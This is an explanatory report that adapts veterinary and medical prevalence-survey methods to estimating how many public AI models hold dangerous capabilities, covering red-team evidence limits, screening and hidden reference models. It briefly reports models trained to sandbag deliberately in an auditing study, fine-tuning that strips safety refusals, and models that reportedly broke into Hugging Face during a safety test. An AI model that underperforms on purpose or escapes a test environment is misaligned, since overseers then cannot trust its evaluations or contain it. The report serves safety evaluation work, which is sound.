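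The sample sizes in real surveys closely match the formula above. Researchers in Sweden wanted 95% confidence of detecting a type of *Salmonella* if at least 1% of sheep herds had it. Their procedure would detect 95% of infected herds, so they needed 3/(0.01 × 0.95), or about 315 herds. They selected 474 because they expected many farmers not to respond, according to *Changes in the risk management of Salmonella enterica subspecies diarizonae*.

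In a plan for lumpy skin disease in cattle, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) used a design prevalence of 3.5% and a test sensitivity of 80%, which requires sampling 106 herds. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* notes that an early field study in Bulgaria found a sensitivity of only 59%, though later trials found 75 to 80%. If 59% were right, negative results from 106 herds would rule out a prevalence above 4.8% instead of 3.5%. These sensitivity estimates span about 20 percentage points, but for tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models, published estimates are very rare.

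Under WOAH's rules, finding the infection at any prevalence normally ends the claim of freedom. But EFSA's *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* stresses that a single positive result doesn't show that prevalence is above the design level. Finding one capable model among 300 sampled would prove that such models exist, but even with a perfect test, the 95% interval for their number on the list of 1.86 million would run from about 160 to 34,000.

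The largest difference between the two cases is contagion. APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, guidance from the US agriculture department's animal health service, advises surveyors to use what they know about transmission when choosing the design prevalence. A disease that spreads quickly is unlikely to stay in one herd in a thousand for long, so a survey that rules out a prevalence of 1% comes close to ruling out the disease. Capabilities don't spread between models in this way. People may copy a capable model thousands of times, or it may stay in one obscure repository for years.

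Veterinary authorities also need evidence beyond the survey. Before a country can declare itself free of a disease, WOAH generally requires a legal duty to report it, an early warning system covering all relevant species, controls that keep out infected imports, and no established infection in wildlife. Analysts must also give older results less weight. Anyone can upload a new model to a public site, usually with no check on what it can do, so a survey that found no dangerous models would have much less supporting evidence and go out of date sooner.

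### Looking for a share and looking for a number

The size of the list hardly affects the sample needed to detect a given share, but it matters greatly if the aim is to detect a given number of models. APHIS uses a formula that R. M. Cannon published in 2001. For a list of N units of which D have the trait, the sample needed to find at least one with confidence c is

n = [1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)] × [N − (Se × D − 1)/2] / Se

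With a test that catches 86% of infected animals, detecting infection at a prevalence of 10% requires testing 33 animals, whether the herd has 1,000 or 100,000. Detecting infection when ten animals are infected requires testing 59 in a herd of 200 and 300 in a herd of 1,000, about 30% of the herd in both cases.

A team would have to test the same percentage of 1.86 million models, about 560,000, to be 95% sure of finding at least one of ten capable models, even with a test far better than any it is likely to have. If the test detected only one capable model in five, testing all 1.86 million would give an 89% chance of finding any of the ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so no sample would be large enough to reach 95%.

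A random survey can distinguish a prevalence of 5% from one of 0.5%, but not ten capable models from none. It is therefore poorly suited to a capability so dangerous that even ten models with it would be too many.

### The limits of a clean red-team result

A similar calculation applies to tests of a single model. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model give harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much we should learn when the testers fail.

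Kaur compares two hypotheses. One is that the model gives harmful answers at an elevated rate p, and the other is that it does so at an acceptable rate r × p. The examples mostly use r = 0.5, since safety reports most often claim to have halved the rate of harm. If n prompts produce no harmful answers, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Λ is the probability of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. Multiplying Λ by the earlier odds that the rate is elevated gives the new odds. A value of 1 means the result leaves the odds unchanged, and a value near 0 means the result is strongly reassuring.

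AdvBench, a widely used public test, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000, a run with no positives gives Λ = 0.77, which lowers a 50% prior probability of the elevated rate only to about 44%. If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, the same result lowers it to about 7%.

Now let N be the largest number of prompts that anyone could afford to run, and let τ be the highest value of Λ that still counts as informative. Solving for p gives the boundary

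p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

With N at 100,000 and both τ and r at 0.5, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. If the elevated rate is lower than that, even N prompts cannot halve the odds. In Kaur's figures, the required number of prompts grows quickly as harm becomes rarer.

| Elevated rate of harmful answers | Prompts needed to halve the odds | To divide them by 10 | To divide them by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
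| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds that the model is dangerous start out even, the evidence should divide those odds by 100 before release. Existing public tests can do that if a dangerous model would test positive on 1 in 100 prompts, but not if it would do so on 1 in 1,000, because the largest of the eight tests that Kaur reviewed has only 2,100 prompts.

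The result below the boundary, which Kaur calls an impossibility, depends on the budget, the chosen standard of evidence and the rule for scoring answers, because changing any of these moves the boundary. A clean run of any size also gives an upper limit on the rate by the rule of three, about 1 in 174 for 520 prompts. A better testing method can provide more evidence than a larger set of prompts. Suppose a skilled team's whole campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts when the elevated rate is 1 in 1,000.

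A high success rate against dangerous models is not enough by itself. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would give Λ = 0.67. These percentages are illustrative. To estimate the success rate against dangerous models, testers need reference models known to be dangerous, and Kaur found that developers almost never report such a rate.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Test sets often contain many prompts written from one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. If an expert runs a campaign of 100 attempts, adapting each one to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur thinks the most likely way to misuse the method in the tester's favour is to count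 those attempts separately.

### When the unit is a model

In a survey of models, the rate of harmful answers becomes the share of models that the test flags, π × Se, and the boundary becomes

π_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × Se × (1 − r))

N is now the number of models a team can test in depth, which is likely to be closer to 1,000 than to 100,000. When one prevalence is twice another, a survey of 1,000 models with no positives divides the odds of the higher one by ten only if it is at least 0.46% with a perfect test, or 2.3% with a test that catches one capable model in five. So even with no positives, the weaker test could not provide tenfold evidence that prevalence was 1% and not 2%.

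Other parts of the problem are easier. Kaur points out that a clean result on test prompts sets no upper bound on harm in real use unless something links those prompts to real requests. Nobody has a list of all future requests to sample from, but a survey team does have a list of public models, and sampling from it at random links the tested models to all the models on the list. Random sampling also meets the requirement for independence between the models.

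When a sample has no positives, the upper limit 3/(n × Se) on the share of capable models, where n is the sample size and Se is the test's sensitivity, assumes that the test's mistakes are independent. Suppose 5% of models are capable and the test catches one capable model in five. If it misses them independently, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of producing no positives, as the rule of three requires. Now suppose all the capable models belong to one family, and the test works on every capable member of one family in five and on none in the others. The chance of no positives is then about 80%, however large the sample, and the formula would give a limit that looks precise but is wrong.

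Kaur's calculation also applies to the test of each model in the survey. If a model counts as dangerous when it gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, and the test consists of AdvBench's 520 prompts, a dangerous model would pass 59% of the time (0.999⁵²⁰). The test's sensitivity would therefore be 41%. If all 300 sampled models passed, the upper limit on prevalence would be about 2.5% instead of 1%. More prompts per model would lower that limit, but with a fixed budget the team would have to test fewer models.

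A single positive can also mean different things for a tendency and a capability. Suppose one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer and the hypotheses are rates of 1% and 0.5%. These rates would produce about five and about three harmful answers on average, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. That reasoning is sound for a tendency, but one confirmed success in a well-designed test may be enough to show that the model has a capability, and the failures then matter much less.

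### Whether a share is the right quantity

Prevalence was useful in Spain because analysts could combine it with deaths to calculate an average risk per infection. The burden of an epidemic is then

deaths = population × prevalence × average risk of death per infection

People differ greatly in their risk, mainly by age, but no infected person can die more than once. With millions of infections, the average is therefore stable enough to use. The equivalent formula for AI models is

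expected harm = number of models × prevalence × average harm per capable model

The last term is the difficult one because capable models can have anywhere from no users to millions, and their ability can range from barely passing the test to guiding a beginner through every step. Anyone who has a capable model's weights can also copy it without limit, so the harm from one model has no upper limit, whereas the harm to one person is capped at a single death.

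An average over such unequal units is nearly impossible to estimate from a small sample. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 models on a list are capable, and one of those has 10 million users while the other 999 have ten each. About 10 million people then have access to a capable model. A team samples 1,000 models at random, counts the users of the capable ones, and multiplies by 100. In 99% of samples the popular model is missing and the estimate is around 10,000 people. In the other 1% it is about a billion. The method is unbiased because the errors cancel over many repetitions, but any single survey will be wrong by a factor of 100 or more. The same sample would give a fairly good estimate of prevalence, the share of models that are capable, at 1% with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

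Real downloads may be nearly as uneven. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* reports that 0.0015% of models account for 95% of downloads, a much higher concentration than Longpre and colleagues found. It also reports that more than 90% of models get at most 15 downloads a month. Weighting models by use would not solve the problem, since one user may be enough to cause severe harm.

Prevalence is more useful for decisions about the testing system, which don't require knowing how much harm each model could do. If an agency learned that 2% of unflagged models were capable, it would know that routine evaluation misses thousands of capable models on a large site and that removing models one at a time would not be enough. It could also estimate how many models it would need to test to find most of the capable ones.

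### The case for testing every strong model

If a few models account for most of the possible harm, random sampling makes little sense. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 models are much stronger than the rest. A simple random sample of 1,000 would miss all 50 about 60% of the time and would rarely include more than two. Testing all 50 would avoid sampling error and give a separate verdict on each, which a developer or regulator needs when deciding whether to release or withdraw a model. The test could still miss a capability.

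The strongest models are the most likely to reach a new dangerous capability first. Most versions that other people make from open models are worse than the originals. *Discovering Hidden Gems* tested hundreds of models derived from Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of general tasks. A model picked at random from that family scored about 60% on average, compared with 71% for the best official version and 75% for the best model overall. The vast majority of uploads were low-quality or broken. Most of the testing budget for a random sample would go to models like these.

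However, general scores can hide large gains in one skill. In the Mistral 7B family, the best little-used model scored 80.7% on school mathematics, while the popular versions reached only 40.6%. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters nearly matched the popular version with 7 billion. If somebody trained a small model on specialised chemistry, its general score might not reflect what it had learned.

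A weaker model may also be more dangerous to leave untested than a stronger one if its weights are open. A company with a closed model can notice misuse and cut off the user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts this with open weights, where the developer can neither detect harmful fine-tuning nor reverse it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, put leading open models less than a year behind leading closed ones.

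Tests of the leading models therefore give some warning about the others. If testers find a dangerous capability in the best closed model, open models may have it within a year, and people will then start making derivatives of them. A survey of the open models would probably find very little before that point, but could later show how widely the capability had spread.

### What a sample of weaker models adds

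Derivatives are numerous and often downloaded, but hardly anyone tests them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* argues that an evaluation before release covers only the model that testers examined. People can then change the model, upload the result, and let others change it again, with no evaluation at any step. Longpre and colleagues attribute 21% of Hugging Face downloads to fine-tuned models, and 7% to models that people have modified at least twice.

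Bengio and colleagues report that modified open image generators are the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Someone who tested only the original generators could have missed what the modified versions can do.

Fine-tuning can also undo a good safety result. *HyperSafe* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, base models gave harmful answers to 1 to 5% of requests on average before fine-tuning and 19 to 31% after. But light fine-tuning seems to change safeguards more than capabilities, so testers who had removed the original model's refusals might already have found any capabilities the fine-tuned versions revealed.

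How much a sample adds therefore depends on how thoroughly evaluators have tested the base models. If they haven't tested them with refusals removed, a sample of derivatives may turn up many capable models, but testing a few dozen base models would have revealed most of them with less work. If they have done those tests well, sampling can be used to look for capabilities the tests could not cover, such as those added through specialised training or by merging models. Nobody knows how common these added capabilities are, and testing the base models can't show it.

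Swiss veterinarians faced a similar choice between testing the most likely cases and sampling at random. In *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues (2011) planned surveys for two cattle diseases, infectious bovine rhinotracheitis (IBR) and enzootic bovine leucosis (EBL). They wanted to be 99% confident of detecting either disease if it was present on at least 0.2% of the country's 52,176 cattle farms. Sampling at random within strata would have required 2,259 farms for IBR and 2,243 for EBL.

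They combined two smaller surveys instead. A random sample of about 1,150 farms gave 90% confidence of detecting the disease, and a second group chosen from the farms at highest risk gave another 90%. If the two are independent, the chance that both miss the disease is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. For IBR the second group needed only 83 farms, including the one farm in the country with all five risk factors, which included imported cattle and a location near the border. The total fell to 1,241 farms for IBR and 1,750 for EBL, and the estimated cost fell by 40% and 8% respectively.

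The savings depended on knowing which farms were at risk. Blickenstorfer and colleagues relied on expert opinion for how large the risks were, and they consider random sampling best only when nobody knows how the risk is distributed. Testers of AI models can easily identify the strongest models, which are likely to matter most. They know much less about which of a million obscure derivatives might be dangerous, so random sampling is easier to justify among those.

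Testing all the strong models would only slightly reduce the size of the random sample. In the list of 100,000, a team with a budget for 1,000 tests could test the 50 strongest models and a random sample of 950 from the rest. If none of the 950 were capable and the test were perfect, the upper limit on prevalence among the weaker models would be 0.32%, compared with 0.30% for a sample of 1,000. At that limit, about 316 of the weaker models would be capable.

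## How a survey of deployed models could be designed

A survey team could test all of the most used models and a random sample of the rest. Suppose it lists 100,000 distinct sets of weights that can generate text. The team puts the 50 most used models in one group, 80,000 others with a known parent model in a second, and the remaining 19,950 in a third. It identifies the parents from publishers' descriptions and fills some of the gaps by comparing weights.

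| Group | Models on the list | Models tested | Found capable | Models each one represents | Estimated capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most used | 50 | 50 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Known parent | 80,000 | 500 | 5 | 160 | 800 |
| No known parent | 19,950 | 250 | 5 | 79.8 | 399 |

The estimate is 10 + 800 + 399, or about 1,210 capable models, which is 1.2% of the list. Without weights, the share would be 20 out of 800, or 2.5%. That figure is too high because the team tested larger shares of the first and third groups, where capable models were more common.

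The variance of the estimated total is the sum over the groups of

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p)/n

where N is the number of models in a group, n is the number tested and p is the share found capable. The most used models add nothing, because the team tested all of them. The other two groups have standard errors of 355 and 176 models, which combine to √(355² + 176²), or about 400. Family ties don't increase this error, because the team drew individual models and not whole families. With only five positives in each random sample, the uncertainty is lopsided, and a method suited to small counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 600 to 2,300 models.

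A simple random sample of 800 would have had almost the same standard error, about 385, but the grouped design also gives a result for each of the 50 most used models and a separate estimate for models of unknown origin.

The calculation so far assumes that the test finds every capable model. If it finds only half of them, the estimate doubles to about 2,420 and the standard error doubles to about 800. A larger sample would not reveal that the test was missing models.

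### Screening every model and testing a few in depth

Running the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks at its largest token limit costs $3,550 per model, so 800 deep tests at that price would cost about $2.8 million. A short set of multiple-choice questions costs far less, so the team might give it to every model on the list and reserve deep testing for a random sample. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling, and *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) traces it to a 1938 paper by Jerzy Neyman.

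The difference estimator combines the two sets of results:

estimated share = average of ŷ over the whole list + average of (y − ŷ) over the deep-tested models

Here ŷ is 1 if the screen flags a model and 0 if it doesn't, and y is the result of the deep test. The second average corrects for the screen's errors. This formula was published in the 1970s. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that it is identical to prediction-powered inference, which AI researchers use to correct the errors of automatic judges.

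Suppose the screen flags 1,000 of the 80,000 models with a known parent. Among the 500 that the team tests in depth, the screen wrongly flagged two models, correctly flagged four, and missed one capable model. It therefore overcounted by 2 − 1 = 1 model in 500, or 160 in 80,000, so the estimate is 1,000 − 160 = 840 capable models.

The standard error now depends on how often the screen is wrong rather than on how common the capability is. The screen made three mistakes among the 500 models, fewer than the five capable models there, so the standard error falls from 355 to about 276. If it had wrongly flagged five more of the 500, the standard error would be about 450, and ignoring the screen would have been better. Surveys of rare traits therefore need a screen with very few false positives. The tuned version that Mozer describes multiplies ŷ by a factor between 0, which ignores the screen,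 and 1, which trusts it fully. This limits how much a bad screen can increase the standard error.

The team should make the correction separately for models with and without a known parent. Mozer shows that if the screen's average error differs between two groups, applying the same correction to both biases the comparison, and testing more models doesn't reduce the bias.

### Testing more of the flagged models

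Most of the 500 deep tests in the example went to models that the screen had cleared and that proved incapable. The team could instead test a larger share of flagged models than of cleared ones and weight the results accordingly. *Accuracy of the Whooley questions and the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale* describes a plan to do this in a study of pregnant women. Midwives would ask every woman a few short questions, and researchers would then interview 54% of those who screened positive and 6% of those who screened negative. Fewer women than expected screened positive, so the researchers changed their target from 400 positives and 200 negatives to 300 of each. A team surveying models could likewise adjust its sampling after a first batch of deep tests.

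The team should test unflagged models as well as flagged ones, because otherwise it would never see a capable model that the screen had missed. Testing only flagged models leads to an error called verification bias, on which *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes.

Suppose 650 of the 1,000 flagged models and 158 of the 79,000 cleared ones are capable. If the team tests 100 flagged and 400 cleared models, the standard error falls to about 180. But there is a 45% chance that none of the 400 cleared models tested is capable. The team would then estimate a total of about 650, with a calculated margin of error of only about 90, which would exclude the true total of 808. The rule of three would better reflect the uncertainty, since with zero positives in 400 tests, there could still be up to about 590 capable models among those the screen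 cleared.

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real data on credit card fraud. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and their prediction model gave 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%. They compared three methods that used predictions to choose which transactions to check. When each method checked 2.5% of the transactions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 63 to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform random sampling. All three methods gave every transaction some chance of selection, but samples that missed the 39 low-probability frauds produced estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

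At that budget, uniform sampling would find between five and six frauds on average, about as many positives as each random group in the survey of models. For a first survey, the team should therefore choose a large share of the models for deep testing without regard to their screen results, even though this finds fewer capable models.

Another way to save money is to run the cheap screen twice and skip the deep tests. Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues (2012) calculated in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* that this can work well in medicine. In one example, 1% of people have a trait, a cheap test is right 95% of the time, and a perfect test costs 100 times as much. Repeating the cheap test gave a standard error almost three times smaller for the same money. But they assumed that a person misclassified once is no more likely than anyone else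 to be misclassified again. A model that fails the screen because it refuses to answer will probably refuse the second time too.

### A working system for rare positives

The image-sharing platform Pinterest already uses weighted sampling to estimate each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain few of them.

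Pinterest's existing safety models give each item a risk score s. The system then draws items with probability proportional to

C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views and ν and γ control how much views and risk affect the draw. The small constant ε keeps items with a score near zero in the running. If a new item has no score yet, the system gives it the day's median so that it can still enter the sample. A language model judges whether each sampled item breaks the rules, and the estimate divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection. A bad risk score therefore makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

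Over a year of daily use, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also check the language model against items labelled by specialists, and send a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. They found that daily changes often came from ambiguous cases or shifts in topic rather than sampling error, and that labelling more items did not make the result more trustworthy in those cases.

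Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each of these areas, so it can expect to find many more violations than a survey of 800 models would find capable models. Its judges also see the whole item, whereas testers have to get a model to show a capability. The sampling method would be easy to apply to models, but without the cheap labelling that makes it so effective for Pinterest.

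### Hiding known positives among the models

The team also needs to know how many capable models its testers miss. It could mix reference models into the sample under random names and see how many the testers find. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar check at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which submits made-up samples that look like real casework to its own analysts, in sections including toxicology and firearms. In most laboratories, analysts know when they are taking a routine proficiency test. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that such tests may inflate accuracy, because analysts may behave differently and the tests tend to be easy.

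The team has to plant a harmless skill in the hidden models, such as carrying out an invented laboratory procedure, and include a task in the tests that calls for it. If the team hides 40 such models among the 800 and the testers find 20, the estimated sensitivity is 50%, with a 95% interval of about 34 to 66%. The corrected estimate of the number of capable models would then be about 2,420, but uncertainty about sensitivity alone could put it anywhere from about 1,800 to 3,600.

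A test with fewer hidden models would reveal very little about the detection rate. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one group of researchers tried to find which models another group had trained to underperform deliberately. The study had ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate a detection rate. Five successes out of ten would give an interval of roughly 19 to 81%. Some methods looked promising afterwards, but by then the researchers knew which models were underperforming, so they treat those results as weak evidence that the methods would work without that knowledge.

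Testers should also receive some models that had similar training but didn't gain the planted skill, so that signs of recent retraining aren't enough to identify the models that have it. Planted abilities may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the check mainly measures how carefully testers apply their methods.

### Models that nobody could test

Some sampled models will fail to run, and some companies will refuse access. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, developed a way to limit the damage from missing tests, using data from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. If a team tests a share τ of its sample and a share γ of those are positive, with no false positives, the true prevalence lies between

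γτ/π_high and γτ/π_low + 1 − τ

where π_low and π_high are the lowest and highest plausible values for the test's sensitivity. The lower limit assumes that no untested unit has the trait, and the upper limit assumes that they all do.

Suppose 50 of the 500 sampled models with a known parent won't run, the other 450 include the five found capable, and the test's sensitivity is between 50% and 80%. Ignoring sampling error, prevalence in that group is then between 1.25% and 12%, or 1,000 to 9,600 models. Nearly all of this range comes from not knowing how many of the 50 untested models are capable.

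Stoye narrows such ranges by limiting how strongly the trait affects the odds of being tested. If capable models are at least as likely to run as incapable ones, the upper limit falls from 12% to 2.2%. If their odds of running are half those of incapable models, the limit is 2.4%. The first assumption is reasonable for broken files, which are unlikely to contain a highly capable model, but less safe for companies that refuse access.

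The screen can help check these assumptions. In *A prevalence study of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Russia*, families of children who screened positive were more or less likely to attend the full assessment depending on the child's screening score, but not on sex or age, so the researchers included the score in their estimate. A survey team could likewise compare the screen scores of models it tested in depth with those of models whose owners refused a deep test. For models that don't run, the team would have only published details, such as size and parent model.

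### Keeping the weights and testing them again

Models are easier than people to survey repeatedly because a test uses up a blood sample but leaves a model's weights intact. A team can retrain one copy to remove refusals and still have the original. Storage is also cheap, since a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and 750 of them would fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Closed models are an exception because only the company can keep an old version available.

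Stored weights let the team separate the spread of a capability from improvements in testing. Suppose a January survey estimates that 1,210 models have the capability. In June, testers apply newer methods to the stored January sample, and the estimate for January's list rises to 1,800. A fresh sample from June's list, tested with the same newer methods, gives an estimate of 2,700. Of the total increase of 1,490, better methods account for 590 and changes in the models on the list account for 900, apart from sampling error.

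Retesting also gives some idea of how much the January test missed. If the newer methods find 30 capable models in the stored sample, including all 20 found earlier, the January test caught at most about two thirds of the capable models in that sample. Antibody surveys can store blood for the same purpose, but the laboratory can't return the patient to their original condition and try a different treatment before testing again.

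### Cost, staff and secrecy

Existing studies of published models have collected data on far more models than they tested. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) retrieved the published details of 834,963 Hugging Face models. It used those details to pick common base models and fine-tuning methods for closer study, because renting the computing power for a much larger study would have been too expensive. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) also started from a census of models on Hugging Face, but its main evaluation covers 14 fine-tuned models from two families. The study chose them partly for their documentation and states that they are not a uniform random sample.

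People who can do the testing are also scarce. If a deep test took a specialist three days, 800 tests would take about 11 years of working time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers of the leading models said companies sometimes gave them days to test, down from weeks, often through a single connection with strict usage limits. A survey of open models would avoid the access problem but compete for the same specialists. New tasks can also be expensive. The head of one testing company told Axios that he would need details of a serious software flaw not yet known to the public to build a harder cyber test, and that details of a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

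Testing can itself be dangerous. Axios reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face on their own during a safety test. A survey team that removes a model's refusals and gives it tools would need to run it on isolated computers and to secure or delete any retrained copies that proved dangerous.

Publishing the results could also help people who want to misuse a model. A list of the capable models would save them most of the work of finding one, and a description of the most effective prompts would help them even more. The team could publish the overall estimate, its margin of error and the sampling method, and give the names only to the developers, the hosting site and a second team that checks the work. Even group totals can help someone find a capable model. If 10 of the 50 most used models are capable, a random pick from that group has a one-in-five chance of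 being capable, compared with about one in 80 for all the models the survey covers. Withholding details makes the survey harder for outsiders to check, but they could still inspect how the team drew its sample if it published a coded record of the selected models before testing and let trusted auditors decode it.

### Comparison with incident reports

Governments and researchers currently learn about many AI harms from news reports collected in public databases. Two papers from 2026 apply methods from public health to these records. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that an incident count mixes three things, much as a count of confirmed infections does:

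recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that somebody reports the harm

Exposure means the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of conversations with a chatbot. A rising count could mean that AI systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that journalists are paying more attention.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) measured how badly such counts can mislead. California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision, so their reports provide something close to a true count. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database never recorded more than four self-driving incidents in a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12. The paper also used each source separately to sort the months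 into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance.

Self-driving cars are unusual in having an official measure of exposure, miles driven. For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), Abraham and colleagues had to estimate exposure from how many users had starred eight software projects on GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. They described this as a pattern in reporting relative to the available tools, not a true rate of harm.

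Mengesha and colleagues used a different approach to estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, they estimated about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with these harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates rely on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and the researchers give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that harm per conversation is falling while exposure grows.

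Legal reporting duties fill few of these gaps. According to Mengesha and colleagues, as of May 2026 the European Union required some providers to report serious incidents, and California required a handful of leading developers to report catastrophic harms and a few other events, with New York due to follow in 2027. None of these rules requires the reports to be public. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that prevalence surveys and companies' own data are needed for harms too widespread or too private for individual reports.

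Abraham and colleagues note that incident databases can't be used to measure risk unless we also know how common the relevant systems are and how often people report incidents. A random survey of models would estimate how common they are. Suppose the databases record 12 incidents involving a certain capability in one year and 24 in the next, while surveys estimate that the number of models with that capability rose from 1,200 to 4,800. Recorded incidents per capable model would have halved, but the team would still need to know whether reporting or the use of each model had changed.

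A survey would also count models whose capability nobody has yet misused, which can't appear in incident reports. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between their daily estimates and confirmed reports from users, which suggests that surveys and incident reports would often disagree. Incident reports would remain the better source on who was harmed and how, because a survey can detect a model's capability without showing whether anyone has used it.
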